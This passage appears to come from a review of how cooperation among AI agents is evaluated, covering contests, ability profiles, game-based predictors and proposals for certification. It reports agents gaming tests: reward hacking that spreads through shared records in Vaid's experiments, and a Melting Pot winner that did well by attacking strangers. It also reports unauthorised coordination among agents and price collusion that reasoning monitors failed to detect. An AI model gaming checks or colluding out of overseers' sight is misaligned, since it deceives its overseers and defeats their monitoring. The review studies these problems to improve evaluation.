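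The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each world. In Territory: Rooms, its agents began with a fixed routine of turning and firing the beam that claims walls. Any neighbour that didn't perform the routine had to be a stranger. The agents then hunted for strangers they could reach, kept out of range of their weapons, and took advantage of the delay before a stranger could fire again.

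In Clean Up, the agents lined up along the west wall. After 35 steps, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest picked apples. The cleaners switched to picking apples if they saw no dirt for a while, or if they saw two or three other players in the water who would clean instead.

Trivedi and colleagues attribute the success of this method to the worlds' fairly intuitive rules, which let the developers watch their agents play and adjust the agents' rules by hand. The contest also made this easier by changing the partners but not the worlds. The entry is good evidence that a team can win a cooperation contest with little general ability to cooperate, because its agents worked well together largely by recognising their own side.

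### Ability profiles from the contest

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the final with Measurement Layouts, a family of statistical models that infer abilities from results and labelled demands. The organisers had labelled each scenario for the presence or absence of 16 demands. Tešić and colleagues dropped three that always appeared together with another label, and six more because scores were no lower in the scenarios that had them. The remaining seven were being a visitor, treating newcomers well, following conventions, reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching and time pressure.

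With labels that are only present or absent, each ability is a number between 0 and 1. Each entry also has a base chance, which stands in for an ability wherever its label is absent. The predicted score is the product of seven numbers, one for each label. For an entry with a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity of 0.5, the predictions are:

- **No demands present:** 0.95⁷, or about 0.70.
- **Only reciprocity demanded:** 0.95⁶ × 0.5, or about 0.37.

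Because the model multiplies the effects of the abilities, an entry can't make up for poor reciprocity by being good at forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues fitted the model to each entry separately. They first treated every value of each ability as equally likely, then used the entry's scores to narrow the range.

Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, so they did especially well in scenarios with none of the seven demands. Some lower-scoring entries were estimated to be better at reciprocity and following conventions than entries that beat them. The entries hardly differed in forgiveness, teaching or handling time pressure. Tešić and colleagues suggest that several leading teams, including the winner, had specialised in scenarios where cooperation brought no advantage.

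That is plausible, but the model isn't enough to confirm it. A scenario with none of the seven demands may still have had some of the six that the analysis dropped because they didn't lower scores. A demand may not have lowered scores because the best entries had the ability to meet it, and the base chance would then include that ability. The treatment of the strangers is more direct evidence that high scores didn't require cooperation.

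The names of the abilities can also be misleading. "Teaching" and "sanctioning" applied to the same scenarios, so the estimate for teaching could just as well describe how an entry dealt with punishment. "Time pressure" likewise applied to the same scenarios as choosing partners and ostracism.

### How well the profiles predicted results

Tešić and colleagues held back a fifth of the results to test the model. The model predicted these results better than the entry's average score did for most entries. Its predictions were poor for several others, and the published profiles cover only entries for which the model explained more than 25% of the variance in the test results.

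This test was easier than it sounds. Each result was an average over five runs of one scenario, and most scenarios supplied 16 results per entry. The test split the data by result rather than by scenario, so the model's training data nearly always included other runs of the scenario it was predicting. The test therefore provides little evidence about how an entry would do in a new situation.

Trivedi and colleagues had earlier tried a harder test with a simpler layout, using the four worlds and four of the labels. They held back about a tenth of each entry's scenarios to test its predictions. The layout had a lower error than the average score for seven of eight entries and tied on the other. For the winner, the mean squared error fell from 0.048 to 0.032. An ordinary machine-learning model reached 0.014, but it had also learned from the other teams' results and gave no ability profile. These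 figures are rough because each entry had only about five test scenarios, repeated three times, but they suggest that the labels carry some information about where an entry will struggle.

### Language agents in Concordia

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to this contest, which tested language agents in 2024. Concordia is a text-based simulation in which a game master reads what each character tries to do and decides what happens.

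Every entry ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so differences between models did not affect the comparison. The 25 teams wrote only the code around the model, such as a memory or a procedure for weighing offers. There were five kinds of situation, in which the organisers varied the time, place and number of players. They tested the entries in 14 scenarios the teams had not seen. As in Melting Pot, an entry might be in the majority or the minority.

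| Situation | What the characters do | Labelled demands |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | play small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, with time to talk first | persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, following conventions, calculation |
| Pub coordination | agree on a pub when friends have different favourites and some pubs may be shut | persuasion, coordination, hidden information, social networks |
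| Haggling | bargain over the price of fruit | negotiation, calculation |
| Labour dispute | decide each day whether to strike for higher wages or go to work | persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation |
| State formation | negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders | persuasion, negotiation |

The contest was meant to reward outcomes that leave both the agent and its partners better off. The designers sorted the possible strategies in each situation into cooperative and uncooperative ones, and based the score on the share of players who acted cooperatively together. This avoids comparing how much different characters value an outcome, but it relies on the designers' judgement of what counts as cooperation. A few scenarios included partners with whom cooperation was a bad idea, to detect agents that cooperate with anyone.

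On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), the entries averaged 0.426. Only five did significantly better than the organisers' baseline agent. These figures are now of historical interest, since the agents used Gemma 2 9B, which was a small model even in 2024. Some agents produced text that made no sense in the game. Several teams reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had tuned their agents too closely to those scenarios.

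Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where the labels included any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Discouraging antisocial behaviour is a form of norm enforcement, such as getting a fellow worker to join a strike instead of earning a day's wages while others strike. A Measurement Layout gave similar results. Persuasion was the main ability separating the best entries from the baseline, and the lowest-scoring entries were weak at norm enforcement.

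The organisers fixed the labels before the contest, so they couldn't have chosen them to fit the results. But they applied the persuasion label to every situation except haggling, so weakness at persuasion is hard to distinguish from agents scoring higher at haggling for some other reason, such as its simple structure. The label for following conventions appears only in the reality show and the one for coordination only in the pub, so their effects are even harder to separate from those of the situations themselves. The evidence that these agents struggled with the more complicated social situations is much stronger than the evidence about which ability they lacked.

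### General scales of demand

Labels that apply to any task, not only to one contest, would let analysts compare results from many tests. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for such labels, each running from 0 (the task doesn't need this at all) to 5 or more. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning, five concern fields of knowledge, and two concern other features that make a task harder, such as having ten simple sums in one question.

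A language model rated 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks on the scales, and these questions became a test battery called ADeLe. Fifteen models took it, and each received an ability profile that doesn't depend on how the others did. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the demand on the second scale exceeds the model's ability. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues report that predictions from the demand levels were more accurate than those of less interpretable methods, especially on new kinds of task. They also found that many benchmarks demand abilities their designers didn't mean to test, or contain too few questions at some levels of the intended ability.

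Only one of the 18 scales is social, covering the modelling of other minds and social cognition. In a typical high-level question, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out, and the model has to say where Sally will look for it. Models that reason at length before answering did better on this scale, as they did on logic. But the questions come from ordinary benchmarks, so a high level shows that a model can work out what a character believes, not that it would notice or correct a partner's mistaken belief during a job.

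### Matching models to workplace tasks

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues applied the same approach to office, factory and service work in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (2026). They labelled about 19,500 benchmark questions for 18 abilities and estimated the profiles of six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-nano. They also asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most for their work.

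Social cognition was among the strongest abilities of all six models. It averaged 4.1, compared with 2.0 for planning actions and 0.3 for keeping track of objects out of sight. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable model for every activity, including building rapport with customers.

The evidence for social skill at work is thinner than the profile suggests. It comes from written tests about beliefs, emotions and social norms, and 92% of the questions that needed social cognition needed only level 1 or 2. An estimate of 4.1 therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve above level 2. The employees also rated how important each ability was, not how much of it their work demands. Prunty and colleagues therefore treat the results as a guide to which models to try out, not as chances of success.

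### How reliable are the labels?

The method depends on the labels. Prunty and colleagues had two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, label every question independently. They dropped two abilities, attention and remembering to do something later, because the two models' labels were almost unrelated, with correlations of at most 0.09. For the other 16 abilities, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. Even on the less consistent scales, the models' labels were within one level of each other on at least 74% of questions, though that is a loose standard on a scale where most questions are at level 1 or 2.

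Agreement between two AI raters doesn't show that they are right, since they may make the same mistakes. The scales also describe what a task demands of a person. Prunty and colleagues point out that a model may solve a coding task by matching patterns where a human programmer would need to plan, so a label that is correct for people could be wrong for models.

### Can the results identify the abilities?

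Even with perfect labels, the results may not contain enough information to tell abilities apart. If every task that needs persuasion also needs planning, no number of failures will show which of the two an agent lacks. Prunty and colleagues had this problem with their 16 remaining abilities and merged them into eight groups. In the Melting Pot final, which had the same problem, an entry could have 816 results, but they came from only 51 scenarios. Repeating a scenario makes its score more precise but doesn't add a new combination of demands.

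Prunty and colleagues tested their method by simulating 20 agents with known abilities and estimating those abilities from the agents' answers. They combined abilities using a rule between averaging them and using only the weakest, which would give the negotiator in the earlier example a 9% chance. For social cognition, the true and estimated abilities correlated at 0.82.

The number of agents also matters. The model includes a constant that raises or lowers all of an agent's chances. Adding 1 to every ability and subtracting 1 from the constant leaves every prediction unchanged, so one agent's results can show that it is better at language than at planning, but not how good it is overall. In simulations, the correlation between true and estimated overall levels was 0.12 when each agent had its own constant and 0.98 when all 20 shared one.

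Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation used the same assumptions to produce the answers and to analyse them. The simulation therefore shows that the method works if tasks combine abilities in the assumed way, but not whether real tasks do. The negotiation example shows how much the estimates depend on that assumption.

### Separating solo ability from joint ability

Nobody has to label any demands if the same test-takers answer questions both alone and with a partner. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) applies this approach to existing data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine with a randomly assigned AI partner, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

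The model gives each person two abilities, θ for working alone and κ for working with the AI. Each question has a difficulty β, which changes by γ when the AI is available. The chance of a correct answer is

- σ(θ − β) alone, and
- σ(κ − (β + γ)) with the AI.

Someone with θ = 0 and κ = 1 would have a 38% chance of correctly answering a question with β = 0.5 alone, and a 62% chance with the AI if γ = 0. A version of the model with two abilities per person was clearly better at predicting held-out answers than a version with one.

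People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right. After adjustment for question difficulty, GPT-4o raised their accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. (Riedl and Weidmann had put the gains at 29 and 23 points in the 2025 version of the paper.) The Llama result is more informative because Llama scored only 39% by itself, so copying its answers would have lowered people's accuracy. GPT-4o scored 71%, so people could have gained about 15 points just by copying it. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone.

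That doesn't hold for every kind of partnership. Riedl and Weidmann applied a similar analysis to an experiment in which people saw an AI's recommendation and its explanation but couldn't reply. People with the AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which people working with AI did not, on average, beat the better of the person or the AI working alone.

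In the full sample, the correlation between solo and joint ability was 0.34, which would mean that solo ability accounts for only 12% of the differences in joint ability. But three questions are a very short test of solo ability. Among people who had answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64, which raises the share to 41%. The higher figure is probably more accurate, though it still leaves 59% of the differences unexplained by solo ability.

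Part of the rest may be skill at judging what the AI knows. Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate how well each person's messages took account of what the AI knew. People with higher ratings did better with the AI, but the ratings had no clear link to how well they did alone. The ratings come from the same conversations that produced the answers, so they can't show that this skill caused the better results.

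In this study, GPT-4o led Llama by 32 points when the models worked alone, but by about six when each worked with people. A leaderboard of solo scores would have greatly exaggerated the difference between them as partners on these questions. Both models are old, though, and a person who knows some physics can correct a weak model where another weak model might not.

### When ability depends on the partner

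Each person in that study worked with only one AI model, so κ may describe how well the person works with AI in general or only how well they work with GPT-4o. Every ability estimated from a contest has the same ambiguity. If an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time with one partner and 40% with another, then under the simple model its ability is 1.4 levels above the task's demand with the first partner and 0.4 below it with the second, a difference of 1.8 levels for the same agent on the same task.

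An agent's performance can depend on its partner. In the mazes, o3 did better with a copy of itself than with GPT-4.1-mini, and its results with GPT-4.1-mini depended on which model spoke first. In Melting Pot, the winner's agents worked well together but attacked strangers, so a single cooperation score would describe neither behaviour.

Labels can account for part of this. Several of the Melting Pot labels, such as reciprocity, partly describe the partners, and Trivedi and colleagues estimated separate abilities for being in the majority and being a visitor. But labels only cover what their author thought of, and detecting an unexpected match or mismatch requires results for every pair of agents. If each model is also paired with a copy of itself, six models form 21 pairs and 25 models form 325, and each pair has to meet many times to distinguish a poor match from bad luck.

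## Whether test results predict behaviour in working teams

A test has predictive validity if its results forecast behaviour outside the test. A trial shift in a restaurant has it if the cooks who do well that evening also do well over the following year. Predictive validity matters a great deal for cooperation tests such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, because AI agents are not deployed to play these games.

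How much a test helps in choosing a model depends on how well its scores predict performance in the team. Suppose a company needs a model for a team of agents and picks the one that scores highest on a test out of ten candidates. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.) The chosen model's expected performance in the team, in standard deviations above average, is 1.54 times the correlation between test scores and performance. That is 0.77 for a correlation of 0.5, 0.15 for a correlation of 0.1, and 0 for no correlation, which is no better than picking at random. The company can look up the models' headline scores for free, so a cooperation test is worth running only if it improves on the forecast from those scores.

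Few studies check whether test results predict behaviour in working teams. The ability profiles from the Melting Pot contest, for example, predicted other results in the same contest but were not tested on working teams.

### Six games, then a job

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested whether a model's play in economic games predicts how well a team of its copies analyses data. They used 41 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In the standard set-up, each model played each game 50 times, with ten players in two groups of five.

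| Game | What each player chooses | What each player gets | Best choice for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link | effort, 0 to 10 | twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus own effort | 10 |
| Common pool | tokens to take from a shared 100, up to 10 | tokens taken, plus a tenth of three times what is left | 0 |
| Common pool with sanctions | the same, then whether to pay 1 token to cost a group member 2 | the same, minus sanctions | 0 |
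| Collective Risk | tokens to give in each of ten rounds, up to 10 | tokens saved, with a 50% chance of losing them all if the players give fewer than 100 in total | 1 per round |
| O-Ring | units to withdraw from a shared 200 for one's own work, up to 10 | 20 if both groups succeed, minus units withdrawn | 6 |
| Public goods | how to split 10 tokens between keeping them, a group pool and a global pool | tokens kept, plus a share of both pools after they grow | all in the group pool |

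O-Ring is named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. A group's output is 1,000 times the fraction of the pool that is left, multiplied by the quality of every member's work. A member's quality is the number of units they withdraw divided by 10. Both groups must reach an output of 50. If everyone withdraws 6, each group produces 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵, or about 54, and each player ends up with 14. If everyone withdraws 5, output is about 23 and each player loses 5. If everyone withdraws 10, both groups easily reach 50, but each player gets only 10.

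Larger models generally played closer to the best joint outcome. A theory-of-mind prompt, which asks models to consider what the other players think and will do, also moved play closer to that outcome, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 (the best joint outcome) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium). Asking models to reason step by step made no clear difference.

The same models then worked as data scientists. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence to prepare a dataset, build a statistical model, evaluate it and write a report. The teams paid for their text from a shared budget of $0.50 to $10, and if it ran out, the report stayed unfinished. The datasets covered animal populations, faulty industrial sensors, patients' responses to treatment and resource mapping. Kumar and colleagues had generated the data artificially, so they knew which patterns a good report should find. GPT-5.4-mini scored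 each report for accuracy, quality of method and presentation, and completeness. The experiment included 17,388 runs under 3,473 combinations of model and conditions.

### What the games predicted

Kumar and colleagues predicted the report scores from all six game measures at once. They adjusted for model size, extended reasoning and three benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), MMLU-Pro (knowledge) and MATH-500 (mathematics). They also adjusted for the task, the budget and whether agents could see it, the team size and the prompt. The table gives the difference in report score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a model one standard deviation higher on one game measure and equal on everything else.

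| Game measure | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link, effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Common pool, tokens taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Common pool with sanctions, tokens taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Collective Risk, tokens given | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring, units withdrawn | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Public goods, tokens in group pool | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

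The 95% interval excludes zero for every figure except +0.043. Only O-Ring withdrawal is associated with lower scores on all three outcomes. Kumar and colleagues sometimes describe this result as models withdrawing from joint work, but in O-Ring a player contributes by withdrawing units. A more natural reading is that models which took more than they needed from the pool also used up the shared budget.

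The other results don't show that more cooperative models write better reports. More effort in Weakest-Link was associated with slightly higher accuracy but lower quality and completeness. In four of the games (Weakest-Link, public goods and the two common pools), it is clear which direction counts as cooperative, which gives 12 figures to check. The more cooperative models did better on four of these figures, the less cooperative models did better on seven, and one is unclear.

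The largest figures are the hardest to interpret. A difference of 0.651 covers most of the quality scale. The two common-pool games are nearly the same, so models that take a lot in one probably take a lot in the other, and an equation that includes both measures can give them large effects in opposite directions. A model one standard deviation higher on both would gain only 0.131 (0.651 − 0.520). When Kumar and colleagues estimated the game measures separately from the report scores, the two effects on quality shrank to +0.418 and −0.261, but their sum hardly changed (0.157). They interpret the contrast between the two games as sensitivity to punishment, but the overlap between the measures could also produce it.

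### Is this more than general ability?

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a cooperative disposition is distinct from general ability. The associations remain after they adjust for three benchmarks and model size, which supports this conclusion. But none of the benchmarks tests writing code or using software tools, and three of the four teams had to do both. A model that is bad at these tasks could write poor reports even if it is cooperative.

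The game scores also partly reflect whether a model understood the rules. Several small models, such as Qwen3 4B, chose close to the maximum in everything. They put nearly full effort into Weakest-Link, which counts as excellent cooperation, and took nearly all they could from the common pool, which counts as greed. In Collective Risk, some of them gave 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round when 1 was enough. Larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B adapted to the rules much better. The prompts may have added to the confusion, since the printed public goods prompt gives each group eight members instead of five.

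The intervals are probably also too narrow. Each model's game measures are the same in all of its results, and the equation has no term for anything else those results share, such as weak coding. If such shared traits account for 10% of the variation that the equation leaves unexplained, then with about 85 results per model, the variance of each estimate should be 1 + 84 × 0.1 = 9.4 times as large, and the intervals about three times as wide. The interval for Weakest-Link and accuracy would run from about −0.015 to +0.053 and no longer exclude zero. The interval for O-Ring and completeness would still exclude zero, running from −0.30 to −0.16.

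Besides comparing models, the experimenters tested the effect of the theory-of-mind prompt. It improved play in the games, but in the data-science work it raised completeness by 0.023 and had no clear effect on quality or accuracy. Making models look more cooperative in the test therefore did little for most of what the teams produced. Models that played more cooperatively also did not use clearly more cooperative language in their team discussions.

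Kumar and colleagues fitted their equation to all 41 models, so their results do not show how well the games predict the performance of a new model, which would be the most useful figure for someone choosing one. The version with separately estimated game measures explained 30% of the variation in accuracy, 41% in quality and 25% in completeness, but these shares include the contributions of benchmarks, tasks and budgets. The study also left out the leading commercial models, partly so that the judge would never grade its own work. The results are a good reason to try such games on larger models and real datasets, but they do not yet justify rejecting a model that plays badly.

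The main attraction of the games is speed. Kumar and colleagues report that the games were a median of 67 times faster than the data-science tasks and used 38 times fewer tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Elsewhere they give 1.5 minutes for one round of all six games and 10.4 minutes for one data-science run, which is only seven times faster, so the two comparisons presumably measure different things. A reliable estimate requires about 20 repetitions of the games, which take as long as three data-science runs, so the games save time only if one set of results predicts behaviour well in many different jobs.

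### Cheating that spreads between agents

Forecasts can also fail because agents change their behaviour when they see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The design and analysis of each experiment were fixed in advance. The agents got programming problems with one faulty visible test, which correct code always failed. The instructions told them not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a passing mark by exploiting flaws in the grading.

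Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. When a shared record contained only honest work, 4% cheated, but when it showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated. Testing the agents only on their own would have underestimated this last rate by a factor of 13.

Part of that increase has little to do with teammates. The team instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents given this statement and an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases, whereas agents in teams without it cheated in 4 of 68. Agents also copied a cheat almost as often when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84) as when it came from a teammate (84 of 84). The record seems to give agents a working method and a sign that it is allowed. A solo test with realistic instructions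 would have revealed some of the risk.

Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well when the record didn't label the cheat, and only 20% of agents cheated. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

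Models differed in how much seeing a teammate's accepted cheat affected them. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 9% cheated with no accepted cheat in view and 86% with one in view. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 17% and 58%. The difference between 9% and 17% may be due to chance, since each group had 78 agents, but a test without the teammate's work did not indicate that GPT-4.1 was the more easily influenced model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view. Vaid notes that in another recent study an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may not hold for other versions or settings.

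To test how far cheating spreads from one agent, Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% after three rounds when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

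That last result shows how much the spread of cheating depends on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that honest code could not pass. In ordinary work honest code usually passes, so models have much less reason to copy a cheat.

### Groups that do worse than their members

Groups can also go wrong without any agent breaking a rule. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but some agents also knew facts that the others didn't, which should have reversed the choice. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, but groups of the other models did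 so in only 17–36%, below the 50% expected by chance.

Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't simply follow from intelligence or good behaviour in individual agents. Its results suggest that intelligence helps, since more capable models did better on this task. But all the models were nearly perfect alone, so their solo results could not have predicted the difference between 85% and 17%.

Some failures can't occur with only one agent. When Anthropic asked agents to run jobs on a system with limited capacity, many of them independently began requesting a slot about 30 times a second. One agent doing this might cause minor trouble, but in one run with many agents, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Copies of the same model tend to make the same choice at the same time, and testing one copy alone can't show the combined effect.

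### Watching agents at work

Observing agents in real jobs avoids the question of whether a test resembles the job. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent running on Claude stocked a small shop in the company's offices and set prices for real customers. It gave too many discounts, so Anthropic added a second agent as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared blind spots.

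Real customers also bring problems that a test designer is unlikely to think of. One employee asked the shop to set a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January. Both agents were enthusiastic until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts for onions.

The trial can't show why the shop improved, because Anthropic replaced the model twice, rewrote the instructions, and added better tools and two new agents during the trial. The employees also grew tired of haggling. Anthropic suspects the shop may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

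Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, has since moved on to larger businesses. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a shop where an agent handles hiring, stock and prices while human attendants serve the customers. According to Fortune (2026), the company's stores and cafés each have a lead agent that oversees other agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Andon Labs says no human makes the decisions. Visits and interviews can show that such teams exist, but not how often they fail or whether another model would do better.

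A field trial can include controls. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 employees. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, one of which decided the actual exchanges. In two versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. Random assignment makes it likely that the model caused these differences. General ability predicted results here, but the task was bargaining for one's own side rather than cooperating.

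The participants barely noticed a difference between the Opus and Haiku deals, rating them 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Asking users whether their agent did well is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what it achieved. The participants were all volunteers who worked at Anthropic, and a market of strangers might be less friendly.

Without random assignment, it is hard to tell whether agents influence one another or merely behave alike. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how cheating spread among research agents through their shared work. In August 2026, the evaluator METR investigated a serious incident in which many agents had coordinated without permission. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that it is still unclear how strong this kind of influence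 is, because agents were unlikely to find the shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by controlling which agents see a cheat, but their task is more artificial.

### Forecasts checked after release

The most direct way to test whether results predict behaviour is to write down a forecast and compare it with what happens. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) did this for individual models. OpenAI took recent conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write a replacement. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used these replies to forecast how often the model would show each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about its use of tools.

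OpenAI's predictions for several GPT-5 models, some made in retrospect, had a median error of a factor of 1.5. A behaviour forecast at 10 cases in 100,000 would typically occur about 7 or 15 times instead. The worst forecasts were off by a factor of roughly ten, and the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. When the rate of a behaviour changed substantially after release, the method predicted the change better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did. GPT-5.2 also showed little evaluation awareness, taking 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones for tests.

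Nobody has yet published a comparable check for teams, and OpenAI's method would need changes to work for them. It regenerates one reply and holds the rest of the conversation fixed. In a team, a different reply from one agent can change what its teammates do next, so the simulation would have to regenerate their turns too. The cheating in Vaid's networks took several rounds to spread, so regenerating one reply would have missed most of it.

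## How evaluations could be redesigned

Researchers have made three main proposals for how a company could measure cooperation before it puts agents to work. It could test the separate properties that lead agents to cooperate, compare models with people on a range of abilities, or watch agents deal with one another and certify those that behave well.

### Testing separate properties

Tilli, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, would break cooperative behaviour into parts and test each part separately. Tilli lists 27 properties in five groups:

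- what motivates the agent, such as altruism or spite
- how well it understands itself and others, including whom it can trust
- how it communicates, and whether it keeps its commitments
- whether it recognises, follows and enforces norms
- how it pursues its goals, including how easily others can exploit it

Not all of these are virtues. The list includes deception and coercion, because they also affect how a meeting between agents turns out.

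The proposal requires research that measures how far an agent has a property and research into how that property affects interactions between agents. Trustworthiness, for example, includes keeping commitments even when doing so puts the agent at a disadvantage. To measure it, testers might have a model make small promises in dozens of unrelated tasks, and then make each promise inconvenient to keep. To study its effects, they could then put models that kept their promises and models that broke them into the same negotiation, and count how many deals held.

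Testing one property in many different tasks makes the result less dependent on the wording of any one task. Small tasks can also look more like ordinary work than a table of payoffs does. Tilli would reserve whole scenarios, such as a simulated market, for checking predictions, such as whether promise-keeping leads to more deals.

Linking properties to outcomes is probably the harder half of the work. Even in pairs, 27 properties make 351 combinations, and some properties may matter only together. For example, readiness to forgive is much safer in an agent that can tell who will cheat again. Tilli acknowledges that past results might become obsolete if researchers had defined a key property badly or left it out.

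Tilli's *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026) adds properties that an agent has only in relation to other agents. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) introduces tests of persuasion, deception and coercion between agents, and reports that these capabilities vary with which models are paired. A persuasiveness score therefore depends partly on which models the testers choose as listeners.

### Comparing models with people

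*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, divides intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give a model private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party would check the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks. A model that did better than 700 out of 1,000 people on social cognition would be at the 70th percentile for that faculty. The model's percentiles for all ten faculties would form its profile.

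Social cognition includes reading social cues, working out what others think, and social skills such as cooperation and negotiation. Cooperation here means working with others toward common goals, so it covers two agents solving a maze together but not one agent making a sacrifice to help a stranger. A companion article, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), lists social cognition among the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five faculties.

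A profile would show whether a model that reasons very well is poor at understanding other people. But Burnell and colleagues leave out propensities, though they consider them critical for deployment decisions. They also say their tests can't replace trials in the actual job, and that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to job performance.

Human percentiles also work better for single agents than for teams, because copies of a model tend to make the same choice. When Anthropic had 30 agents build a game together, 18 independently gave their code branch the same name.

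### Certifying agents by what they do together

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues for judging agents by what happens when they interact. Its evidence comes from a game in which rival sellers repeatedly set prices. Agents running on versions of DeepSeek-R1 kept prices above the competitive level without making any agreement, even when prompted not to collude.

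Reading the agents' reasoning didn't reliably reveal the collusion. When the experimenters altered the model's internal activity to push its pricing in one direction or the other, profits ranged from 1% to 78% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopoly would earn. Yet a model that read the reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32–34% throughout, and seven different models used as judges also failed to track the change. So reasoning can look the same whether an agent competes or colludes, at least after somebody has tampered with the agent. Without tampering, the reasoning changed noticeably when the prompt told agents to collude, so it still has some value as evidence.

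The paper proposes four rules for a certificate:

- The tests stay off the public internet, and the testers replace them often.
- The score comes from actual prices and profits, not from what the agent says it intends.
- The agent meets varied partners, including its own copies, known colluders and known competitors.
- The certificate covers one fixed prompt template, and lapses if anyone adds instructions, retrains the model or alters its internals.

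*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) also proposes that certificates expire after a set time and become void whenever the model version or the agent's code changes. Its pilot study did not test whether these rules work.

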